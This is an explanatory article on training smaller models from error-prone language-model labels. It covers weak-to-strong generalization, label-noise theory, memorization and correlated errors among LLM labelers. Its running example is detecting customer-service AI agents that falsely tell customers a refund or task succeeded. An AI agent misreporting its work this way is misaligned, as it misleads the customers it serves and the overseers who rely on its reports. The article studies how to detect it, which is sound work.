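# Training on labels from an unreliable language model

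## What does it mean for a model to beat its own training labels?

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples paired with answers, called labels. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that somebody has marked "spam" or "not spam", and training adjusts the filter until its outputs match the marks. For a long time, people supplied most labels by hand. Language models now supply a growing share because they are fast and cheap, but they get many of the labels wrong. A model trained on those faulty labels can still end up more accurate than the labels are.

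The *labeler* produces the training labels and can be a language model, a person, or a hand-written rule. Many papers call it a teacher or a weak supervisor. The *student* is the model that trains on those labels. A *weak label* comes from an unreliable labeler, but the student trains on it as if it were true. A *trusted label* is one that somebody has checked well enough to treat as true. The *label error rate* is the share of weak labels that are wrong.

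"Checked well enough" is a matter of degree. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Different doctors agreed on the grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same image again later agreed with their own earlier grade only 70.7% of the time. The researchers therefore used test-set grades from three retinal specialists, who discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Those grades are trusted labels, though some could still be wrong.

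### Where the practice came from

Learning from unreliable labels is older than language models. In distant supervision, a program matches a database of known facts against raw text and labels the passages where it finds a match. In crowdsourcing, many workers label overlapping sets of items, and a statistical model estimates how reliable each worker is. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) brought such sources into one framework using labelling functions, which are small programs that each label some of the examples and skip the rest. For film reviews, one might be "if the text contains 'incredible', mark it positive". These functions overlap and conflict, so the method estimates the accuracy of each one from how they agree and disagree, without any true labels, and weights their labels accordingly. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes the software that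 brought the idea into wider use, and reports that the resulting models performed on average within 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

Distillation, the other ancestor, starts from a labeler that is better than the student. In 2006, Buciluă and colleagues trained a small model to mimic the predictions of a large group of models that needed too much computing power to be practical. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the method further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained the student on the large model's probabilities for every possible answer, which hold more information than the top answer alone. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities.

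Knowledge distillation was meant to lose as little accuracy as possible, but a student with the same architecture as its labeler can sometimes become more accurate than the labeler, according to the history of the method in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the students in that earlier work also had access to true labels, so this isn't quite a case of a model beating its own training labels.

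Language models brought the two lines of work together. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to label data. On a sentiment task, each GPT-3 label cost about $0.002, compared with $0.11 for a human label. Much smaller models trained on enough of these labels often outperformed GPT-3, though human labels still gave better results when the budget was ample. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) kept the older framework but replaced hand-written labelling functions with prompts to a language model. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on tweets and news articles, at roughly a thirtieth of the price.

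In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), using more machine labels partly made up for their lower quality. Students trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1 (a score that combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right) than students trained on the same number of machine labels. Training on all 11,451 machine labels cut the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. All the machine labelling, including the comparison of three candidate labelers, cost less than $0.70.

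### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can change bookings and issue refunds through software tools. Sometimes the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. The company has 10,000 transcripts and wants a cheap detector. It uses a large language model, the labeler, to label each transcript by whether the agent falsely reports success, and then trains a smaller model, the student, on those labels. Of the 10,000 labels, 2,000 are wrong, so the label error rate is 20%.

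That rate is plausible. Advani checked 200 failed runs by hand for whether the agent had claimed success or admitted failure, and GPT-5 agreed with 83.5% of the human labels.

For simplicity, about half of the 10,000 transcripts contain a false report, so plain accuracy is a fair score. The proportion can be much lower in ordinary traffic. Advani counted 616 false successes among 9,876 customer-service transcripts, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 94% of the time on that collection.

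### Why it looks impossible

Each transcript *x* has a correct answer *y*(*x*), a weak label *ỹ*(*x*) and a student's answer *f*(*x*). In its simplest form, training looks for the *f* that disagrees with *ỹ* as rarely as possible. A student that copies the labeler perfectly, with *f* = *ỹ* everywhere, gets the best score on that objective but is wrong on exactly the 20% of transcripts where the labeler is wrong.

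A student can be right where its labeler is wrong only on transcripts where the two disagree. It follows that the two error rates can never differ by more than the rate of disagreement:

|student's error − labeler's error| ≤ share of examples on which student and labeler disagree

To bring its error down from 20% to 12%, the student has to contradict the labeler on at least 8% of transcripts, and these disagreements are errors under its training objective. It also has to contradict the labeler where the labeler is wrong. If it reversed a random 8% of the marks, it would mostly change correct ones, and its error would rise to 24.8%.

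On this reasoning, a capable student is a liability because it can fit every mistake. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) observe that powerful classifiers do not reproduce their labelers exactly in practice, though they grant that a powerful enough one seemingly should. The belief that it must is still common. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a paper on matching software vulnerabilities to the attack techniques they enable, treats label quality as a hard limit on any supervised model.

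A model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Guan and colleagues replaced half of the labels in a set of handwritten digits with wrong ones, and the network they trained on the result misread only 2.29% of new digits, against 1.01% with clean labels. This result depends on the errors being random, whereas a language model's errors tend to follow patterns. But random errors can't fully explain how models beat their labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) poses the question of how a language model that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a language model labeler at 70% and finish at 75%.

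### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of how much a student gains on its labeler comes from Burns and colleagues, who ran experiments at OpenAI on what they named weak-to-strong generalization: a stronger student outperforming the weaker labeler whose labels it trained on. Their procedure has three steps. They train a small model on trusted labels and have it label fresh examples, which makes it the labeler. They train a larger model on those weak labels. Finally they train the same larger model on trusted labels, and its performance is the *ceiling*. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

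PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

where each term is a score on test examples that none of the models trained on. In the running example, let the labeler score 80% and the student 88%, and suppose the same student would have scored 92% with trusted labels. Then PGR = (88 − 80) / (92 − 80) = 8/12, or about 0.67. The student has closed two thirds of the distance between its labeler's performance and its own performance under good supervision. A PGR of 0 means that it does no better than the labeler, and 1 that the faulty labels cost it nothing. Below 0, the company would have got more accurate marks by keeping the labeler.

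PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gain. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter student on science questions under two labelers. The student reached 77.9% accuracy with a labeler at 64.7%, and 88.1% with a labeler at 83.8%. The ceiling was 93.4% both times. The gains were 13.2 and 4.3 points, but the PGRs were nearly identical, at 0.46 and 0.45. The same experiments also produced negative PGRs. On a set of yes/no reading questions with a labeler at 64.9%, one training method meant to improve on plain imitation left the student at 62.2%, a PGR of −0.11. When the labeler is already close to the ceiling, the denominator is small, so a single point of measurement noise can change the PGR substantially.

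The ceiling is only the result of training one particular model on one set of trusted labels, so a student could in principle exceed it. Measuring the ceiling requires a full set of trusted labels, which people who resort to weak labels don't have, so PGR is mostly a research tool. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to score AI agents that searched for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the best method that two of the researchers tuned by hand reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97.

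### Three different claims

When people say a model "beat its labels," they have usually shown that the student scores higher than the labeler. This comparison matters to a company choosing which of the two to run, though a student that only matches its labeler may still be worth using if it is cheaper.

Whether the weak labels did the student any good is a separate matter. Here the right comparison is with the *untrained baseline*, the student's performance before any training on the weak labels. If the student is a modern language model, one can simply ask it whether the agent in a transcript falsely reports success, and it may do well without seeing a single label. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, met this situation when they trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. In their experiments a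 strong model with no task training could greatly outperform a weaker model that had been through it. So they measured progress from the untrained model upwards and not from a weaker model, and called the result the supervision gap recovered. Carried over to weak labels, their measure is

(student − untrained baseline) / (ceiling − untrained baseline)

The two measures can support opposite conclusions. In each row below, the labeler scores 80%, the trained student 88% and the ceiling 92%, and only the starting point changes.

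| Untrained baseline | Effect of training | PGR | Gap recovered from the untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +38 points | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 86% | +2 points | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90% | −2 points | 0.67 | −1.00 |

In the bottom row, the student clearly outperforms its labeler, but training made the student worse. PGR alone cannot distinguish that case from the top row, where the student could not do the task before training and learned it entirely from labels that were 20% wrong.

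Reaching the ceiling is the strongest of the three claims, and it bears on whether to pay for better labels. The student scores 88% and the ceiling is 92%, so trusted labels for all 10,000 transcripts would gain the company four points. A company that already holds a few trusted labels could also train the student on those alone. To cover this option, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) reports a second ratio alongside PGR: the error of a strong model trained only on the limited trusted labels, divided by the error of the student trained on weak ones. A ratio below 1 means the strong model did better with the trusted labels alone.

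### A truth the labeler did not supply

All of these comparisons need a standard of correctness that does not depend on the labeler. Suppose the labeler again makes 2,000 mistakes on 10,000 new transcripts, and the student makes 1,200. The student might correct 1,200 of the labeler's mistakes, copy the other 800, and get 400 transcripts wrong that the labeler had right. It would then score 88% against the true answers but 84% against the labeler's, matching the labeler on 7,600 correct answers and 800 mistakes. A perfect imitator would score 100% against the labeler's answers, and a flawless detector would score 80%. A team that tests on held-out weak labels would therefore rank these three candidates in the reverse of their true order.

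Labels from a second language model are a doubtful substitute for human labels as a test standard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared labels from the model Llama with labels from human crowd workers and found an average F1 of .44. With GPT-4's labels as the standard, Llama's score rose to .62. Reported performance also rose when the standard was labels that people had assigned while reviewing a language model's suggestions, so a test set labeled by people is not necessarily independent of language models.

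There are better standards for false success, because the agent's actions leave records. In Advani's customer-service data, a program determines whether the task failed by comparing the final state of the database with the state the task called for. Whether the agent *claimed* success is harder to determine. That label comes from a set of text patterns, and human checkers agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of the 200 runs they reviewed. In a second collection, agents that operate personal apps write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so both the outcome and the claim come from records. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gets exact labels by using a program to insert one fault at a time into correct runs of a simulated support desk, so the right answer for all 400 transcripts is known before any model reads them.

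Other questions have no such record. If a company wants to know whether a message is rude, the claim that a student is more accurate than its labels has no definite meaning until someone decides whose judgement counts. If the company instead wants to know whether a particular language model would call the message rude, that model's labels have an error rate of zero by definition, and no student can beat them.

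## Why do random labelling errors average out?

Suppose the 2,000 wrong labels among the 10,000 transcripts were random, as if someone had reversed each label in a perfect set with probability 0.2. Suppose also that nine transcripts are alike in every way that matters, and in each the agent announces a refund that the database doesn't contain. A student that can't tell the nine apart has to give them all the same answer, and it disagrees with the fewest labels when it gives the majority label. Each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the majority of nine has only about a 2% chance, and that chance falls quickly as the group gets larger.

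The same cancelling happens across a whole dataset, even though real transcripts don't come in neat groups of nine. A line of algebra describes this cancelling.

### The disagreement identity

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the simplest kind of random noise. Every label has the same probability η of being the wrong one of two, whatever the example contains and whatever happened to the other labels. Let *e* be a classifier's true error rate. On a new example, the classifier can disagree with the noisy label in two ways. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)*e*, or the label is wrong and the classifier is right, which has probability η(1 − *e*). If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two answers. Adding the two cases gives

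disagreement with the noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

With a label noise rate of η = 0.2, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels, a classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23%, and a classifier with a true error of 12% disagrees with 27.2%. The noise raises these disagreement rates and brings them closer together, but it doesn't change their order, so the classifier with the fewest expected disagreements is still the most accurate. This holds even when none of the available classifiers is perfect, as Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

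If the labelling model mislabels 20% of transcripts at random, nothing in a transcript predicts whether its label is wrong. No classifier can therefore learn to imitate the labelling model perfectly, and on transcripts it hasn't seen, it will disagree with at least 20% of the labels on average.

The argument needs η to be below one half. At exactly one half, the factor (1 − 2η) is zero, every classifier disagrees with half the labels, and the labels carry no information. Above one half, the classifier that agrees with the most labels is the least accurate. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, tested error rates both below and above one half. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a language model, on two-choice questions about everyday physics, with labels from three simulated annotators who each covered a separate part of the data. Trained on correct labels, the largest version scored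 77.8%. In the three noisy settings, about 37%, 50% and 63% of the labels were wrong, assuming the annotators had equal shares. The model scored 75.1%, 52.0% and 26.3% respectively, having learned in the last setting to choose the wrong answer.

With more than two possible answers, the limit is higher. On a set of four-choice science questions, the same model scored 61.4% with 63% of the labels wrong, against 71.6% with correct ones. The errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, at about 21% each, so the right answer was still the commonest label at 37%. (Some of that accuracy may be knowledge that Flan-T5 had before the training.)

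### What the noise costs

Random noise makes good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. At η = 0.2, a classifier with 5% true error looks only 3 points worse than a perfect one. The sampling error of a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many examples. In general the factor is 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 6 at 30% noise, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. By this rule of thumb, the company's 10,000 weak labels are about as informative as 3,600 correct ones.

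Angluin and Laird turned the argument into a guarantee. Suppose a learner has *N* candidate rules, one of which is the true one, and picks whichever disagrees least with *m* noisy examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it picks has a true error below ε, provided that

*m* ≥ 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

where η_b is any known upper limit on the noise rate that is itself below one half. The proof starts from the identity. A rule with true error ε or more must disagree with the labels at least ε(1 − 2η) more often than the true rule does. If every rule's measured disagreement lies within half that gap of its expected value, no bad rule can win. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray, gives the number of examples that one rule needs. Spreading the permitted failure probability δ over all *N* rules brings in the logarithm.

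With a million candidate rules and 20% noise, the bound requires about 10,600 examples to get less than 10% error with 99% confidence. With a billion rules, it requires about 14,500. The bound is loose, since Laird later replaced the 1/ε² with 1/ε, but noise does increase the number of examples needed. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result to infinite sets of classifiers, where the number of examples also grows in proportion to 1/(½ − η)², and no method can do much better.

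Angluin and Laird also showed that the learner can estimate the noise rate from the noisy labels alone. The true rule disagrees with those labels at a rate of exactly η, so the lowest disagreement among the candidates estimates η. This relies on the true rule being one of the candidates. If the company's best possible student has an 8% true error, the lowest disagreement will be 24.8%, and the company will overestimate its labeler's error rate.

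The guarantee is also hard to use in practice, because finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable. Angluin and Laird proved this even for rules as simple as "all of these features are present". Neural network training instead reduces a smoother penalty step by step, and how well that works under noise depends on the penalty.

### When one kind of mistake is more common

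A labeler that reads transcripts for false reports will probably miss some more often than it invents them. Suppose it misses 35% of the false reports and wrongly flags 5% of the honest transcripts, with chance deciding which ones. A table of true answers against labels, called a confusion matrix, then looks like this:

| | Labeler flags it | Labeler doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 transcripts with a false report | 3,250 | 1,750 |
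| 5,000 honest transcripts | 250 | 4,750 |

The labeler still makes 2,000 mistakes, but the identity no longer applies because there are now two flip rates. This is class-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on the example's true answer.

The unequal error rates skew the student's decisions on ambiguous transcripts. Let *p* be the probability that a transcript contains a false report, given everything the student can read in it. The probability that its weak label is a flag is 0.65*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), or 0.05 + 0.6*p*. A student that fits the labels well flags a transcript when a flag is the more likely label, which happens only when *p* exceeds 0.75. It therefore does not flag transcripts that are 60% or 70% likely to contain a false report. If the labeler missed 55% of the false reports, the probability of a flag would never exceed 45%, and the student would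 flag nothing.

Still, a higher *p* always means a higher chance of a flag, so a student can learn from these labels which transcripts are more suspicious than others. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telling gamma rays from other particles, likewise argues that under class-dependent noise, a good scoring function can be learned directly from the noisy labels, and only the threshold is hard to choose.

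Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, built the correction into training. A *loss* is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and the simplest one is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write ρ₊ for the share of true positives that the labeler gets wrong and ρ₋ for the share of true negatives. If ℓ(*y*) is the loss when the label is *y*, their corrected loss is

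ℓ̃(*y*) = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ) ℓ(*y*) − ρᵧ ℓ(−*y*)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

where −*y* is the opposite label. The two rates must add up to less than 1. In the example, ρ₊ = 0.35 and ρ₋ = 0.05. Say the student flags a transcript:

- If the weak label is also a flag, the corrected loss is (0.95 × 0 − 0.35 × 1)/0.6 = −0.583.
- If the weak label is not a flag, it is (0.65 × 1 − 0.05 × 0)/0.6 = 1.083.

These values average to exactly the penalties that true labels would have given, although each looks odd on its own. When the transcript contains a false report, the student gets the first value 65% of the time and the second 35% of the time, for an average of 0. When the transcript is honest, the proportions are 5% and 95%, for an average of 1. The same correction works for any bounded loss, but it increases variance because dividing by 0.6 magnifies every fluctuation.

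Their other method only changes the weights. With these flip rates, disagreeing with a flag should get a weight of 0.65 and disagreeing with a non-flag 0.35. The higher weight for flags makes sense because 93% of this labeler's flags are correct, but only 73% of its non-flags are.

In tests by Natarajan and colleagues, the corrected loss reached 98.5% accuracy on an artificial, cleanly separable dataset with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy was lower on small real datasets. On one of heart patients, with fewer than 300 cases, it was 83.0% at 20% noise and 57.0% at 40%. Correction removes the bias from noise, but training with 40% noise still requires 25 times as much data. The method also requires the flip rates, which they chose by checking performance on held-out noisy labels.

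Some losses need no correction when the flip rates are equal. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that correcting the 0-or-1 loss then only stretches and shifts it. At 20% noise, the penalties 0 and 1 become −⅓ and 1⅓, and the same classifier has the lowest total. In general, a loss tolerates this noise if the penalties for an answer under the two possible labels always add up to the same constant *C*. With flip rate η, the average penalty is then η*C* + (1 − 2η) × the true penalty, which is the disagreement identity again. Absolute error meets this condition because a student that gives the right answer probability *p* has a penalty of 1 − *p* if the label is right and *p* if it is wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, doesn't meet it. A student that is 99% sure of the right answer has a penalty of 0.01 when the label agrees and 4.6 when it doesn't,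 so wrong labels produce very large penalties for the students that are most nearly right. Absolute error limits these penalties, but students trained with it learn slowly from difficult examples with correct labels, and people have proposed compromises between the two losses.

### Large networks can memorise the noise

The identity applies to new examples. On the training examples, a large enough network can reduce its disagreement with the labels to zero by memorising each wrong one. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes early experiments in which ordinary deep networks fit an entire dataset of random labels, which standard theory couldn't explain. It also reports that Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns first and fit the contradictory labels later. Before the network fits those labels, wrongly labelled examples tend to have a higher loss than correctly labelled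 ones, and many methods use this difference to find and drop suspect labels.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured when small, plain neural networks memorise wrong labels. After five passes through data with 20% noise, the network gave the correct answer on 96% of the training examples whose labels were wrong. With 80% noise, it still did so on 83% of them. Accuracy on new examples peaked between the third and sixth passes, memorising began around the tenth to twelfth, and after 200 passes the network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. Stopping at the peak would have kept most of the benefit. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2020 result by Li and colleagues that a very large network's weights must move a long way from their starting point before it can overfit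 noisy labels, which gives some theoretical support for stopping early.

Networks don't always fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels first. Each training step used the whole dataset, and the proposed explanation is that a wrongly labelled example can then influence training more than a correctly labelled one. Anyone who relies on early stopping should therefore check accuracy during training rather than assume that the first few passes are safe.

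Memorising wrong labels may also do less damage than expected. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the sums labelled wrongly. Around step 4,000, the model gave the right answer to nearly all of the wrongly labelled sums. It then memorised the wrong answers but stayed almost perfect on new sums. When the researchers decoded the model's provisional answers from its intermediate layers, the correct digit still appeared for about half of the memorised sums, and the last layer then replaced it with the wrong one. They expect this not to hold when a larger share of the labels is wrong.

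### Fine-tuning language models on flipped labels

Most students today start from a language model that already knows a great deal, so the experiments that bear most directly on them are on fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped random labels on Yelp reviews, which the models had to mark positive or negative. All three models are old or small by current standards. Accuracy on new reviews, in percent, was:

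| Share of labels flipped | None | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 100 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 20% of the labels wrong, every model was more than 90% accurate. If we take the labels' accuracy as the labeler's score, the performance gap recovered was 0.95 for GPT-2, 0.74 for Qwen2 and 0.82 for Llama-2. With 40% wrong, Llama-2 was still 25 points more accurate than its labels, but Qwen2 was less accurate than its labels and below the 70% it had scored before training. Llama-2 did best with 30% of its labels flipped, which is almost certainly not a real effect, so differences of a point or two in this table mean little.

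Limiting how much a model can change may help it resist label noise, but it isn't always enough. The same paper cites work from 2024 in which adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed, resisted label noise better than full fine-tuning, apparently because they have less room to memorise. But Qwen2 and Llama-2 both used adapters here, and Qwen2 still collapsed. Longer training seems to hurt. When Ghiasvand and colleagues trained a mid-sized Flan-T5 five times as long on mostly wrong labels, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 42.3% to 40.1%.

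### The assumption underneath

The argument so far assumes that errors are unrelated to the content of the examples, apart from the true answer. Some transcripts can be harder than others without much harm, as long as each is still more likely than not to get the right label (*Massart noise*), because the true answers then remain the best fit to the labels. But once errors outnumber correct labels on even one kind of example, the true answers are no longer the best fit, even if the average error rate is low. Angluin and Laird give an example in which one kind of item makes up 10% of the data and gets the wrong label 60% of the time, while another makes up the remaining 90% and gets it 48% of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average error rate, but a rule that is wrong about every item of the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2%. More data would make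 the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule.

The freedom to choose where the errors go matters more here than bad intent. Diochnos shows that if an adversary can reverse a label only when a coin flip allows it, learning is no harder than with random noise. If the adversary can also replace examples with ones it chooses, no method can guarantee an error below 5% once the adversary controls about 4.8% of the data.

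Lang and colleagues point out that when the labels come from another model, each input gets either a right label or a wrong one, so the flip rate for that input is 0 or 1, and the models of noise in this section don't apply. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites evidence that this difference matters in practice. In a 2022 study, BERT, an earlier language model, coped well with artificial random errors but lost a good deal of accuracy when the errors depended on the text. If a labeller misreads one of the nine matching transcripts, it will probably misread the other eight for the same reason, and the majority label will be wrong too.

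## What kinds of mistakes do language models make as labelers?

Most of a language model's labelling mistakes are *patterned errors*. These depend on the content of the example, so similar examples get the same wrong label.

### Asking the same model again

When a language model labels a text, it gives each possible answer a probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely continuation, so the same model, prompt and text produce the same label every time, unless small numerical differences between runs change it.

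Higher temperatures add variation, though often not much. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, ran GPT-4 five times at temperature 0.5 to find habits of biased thinking, such as predicting the worst, in messages that people had written to therapists. For more than 90% of the messages, at least one label came up in all five runs. Overall agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.78 for GPT-4 at this setting but only about 0.5 for GPT-4o at temperature 0.7. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

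Taking the majority of several runs reduces this variation but doesn't correct the errors that the labeler makes every time. Suppose the company's labeler gets 6,000 of its 10,000 transcripts right every time and 1,500 wrong every time, and has a 20% chance of error on each of the other 2,500 in any given run. One run would produce about 2,000 errors, and the majority of five runs would produce about 1,645. Even with a thousand runs, the 1,500 consistent errors would remain.

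Consistent labels can also look better than they are, because a consistent rule is easier to learn whether or not it is right. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained and tested on machine labels scored higher than those trained and tested on human labels, but experts who compared the two sets of labels had no clear preference.

### Mistakes that gather in one place

The previous section's confusion matrix gives each class a single error rate. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, tested whether a language model's errors fit that description. They had GPT-3.5 label documents by topic in five networks of linked documents, such as papers that cite each other. They grouped similar documents into clusters and measured the model's accuracy for each class within each cluster.

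In DBLP, a collection of computer science papers, the model correctly labelled 64.7% of the papers whose true class was "Database". Its accuracy was 81.0% in the easiest cluster of those papers and 21.6% in the hardest. DBLP has only four classes, so the 78.4% of papers mislabelled in the hardest cluster were split among at most three wrong labels. At least one of those labels must have been given to 26% or more of the cluster, making it more common than the right label. A student that learns the most common label for that cluster will therefore learn a wrong one.

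Small clusters can differ by luck, so the researchers divided the variation between clusters by the variation that sampling alone would produce. If error rates depended only on the class, this ratio would be about 1. It averaged between 14.8 and 125 on the five datasets, and 1.1 in a control where the researchers made the errors depend only on the class. The gap between the best and worst clusters averaged 55 to 71 points on four of the datasets, but 14 points on PubMed, a set of medical papers.

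GPT-3.5 is old, and there is less evidence about newer labelers. Thapaliya and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini relabel the same documents and reran their training method, which requires more evidence in clusters where it estimates the labeler to be unreliable. The method beat its strongest rival in eight of ten comparisons. They say the newer model's errors are still uneven on two of the datasets, but they don't report its accuracy by cluster. With the older labels, the reliability estimates added only about half a point of accuracy, so most of the method's lead probably comes from its other parts.

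### What a vote can add

Taking the majority label from several models can correct one model's repeated mistakes, but only if the other models don't share them. Suppose three labelers are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three make identical mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, which is no better than using one labeler.

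Partly overlapping mistakes can hurt a majority vote more than identical ones. If three labelers were each 80% accurate, but exactly two of them were wrong on 30% of the examples and none was wrong on the rest, the vote would be only 70% accurate. If no two were ever wrong on the same example, the vote would be perfect. The value of a vote therefore depends on how the errors overlap, which can't be determined from the individual accuracies.

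### Different models, same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies.

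*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed the same question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how a panel of models compares with one whose members make independent errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The models' vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a vote with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about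 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli sums this up as an effective number of votes. For *k* labelers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* correlated quantities reduces random variation only as much as averaging this smaller number of independent quantities. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature barely changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

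People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so the human majority isn't always the only defensible answer. But this disagreement doesn't account for the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.4 independent votes. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. Yet a vote of six leading models and five small ones was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% from GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models made many more errors.

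Different models' errors are also correlated outside classification. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

### Agreement without accuracy

High agreement between models doesn't prove that their labels are good. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three recent models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, diagnose why the pupil went wrong in each of 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions. The models chose among five diagnoses, including "procedural slip" and "conceptual gap", or marked the excerpt "not applicable" if it didn't contain enough evidence. Two people labelled the excerpts separately and then settled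 their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' answers.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, was between 0.755 and 0.781 for each pair of models, but between 0.524 and 0.597 for each model and the final human labels. The researchers had chosen 0.70 in advance as their benchmark, so a team that checked the models only against each other would have accepted these labels. The models' majority vote had a kappa of 0.568 with the human labels, lower than the best single model's 0.597.

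Whatever the right diagnosis was, the models' most common wrong one was "conceptual gap". They gave it to 35% of the excerpts that people had marked "not applicable". In one of these, the pupil correctly works through two steps of a division before the recording breaks up, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

The study is small and uses deliberately difficult cases, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.588 before they talked. A single model therefore agreed with the final labels about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Even so, a student trained on the models' labels would learn to report conceptual gaps where there are none, and a vote among the models would not remove this bias.

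### Estimating accuracy from agreement

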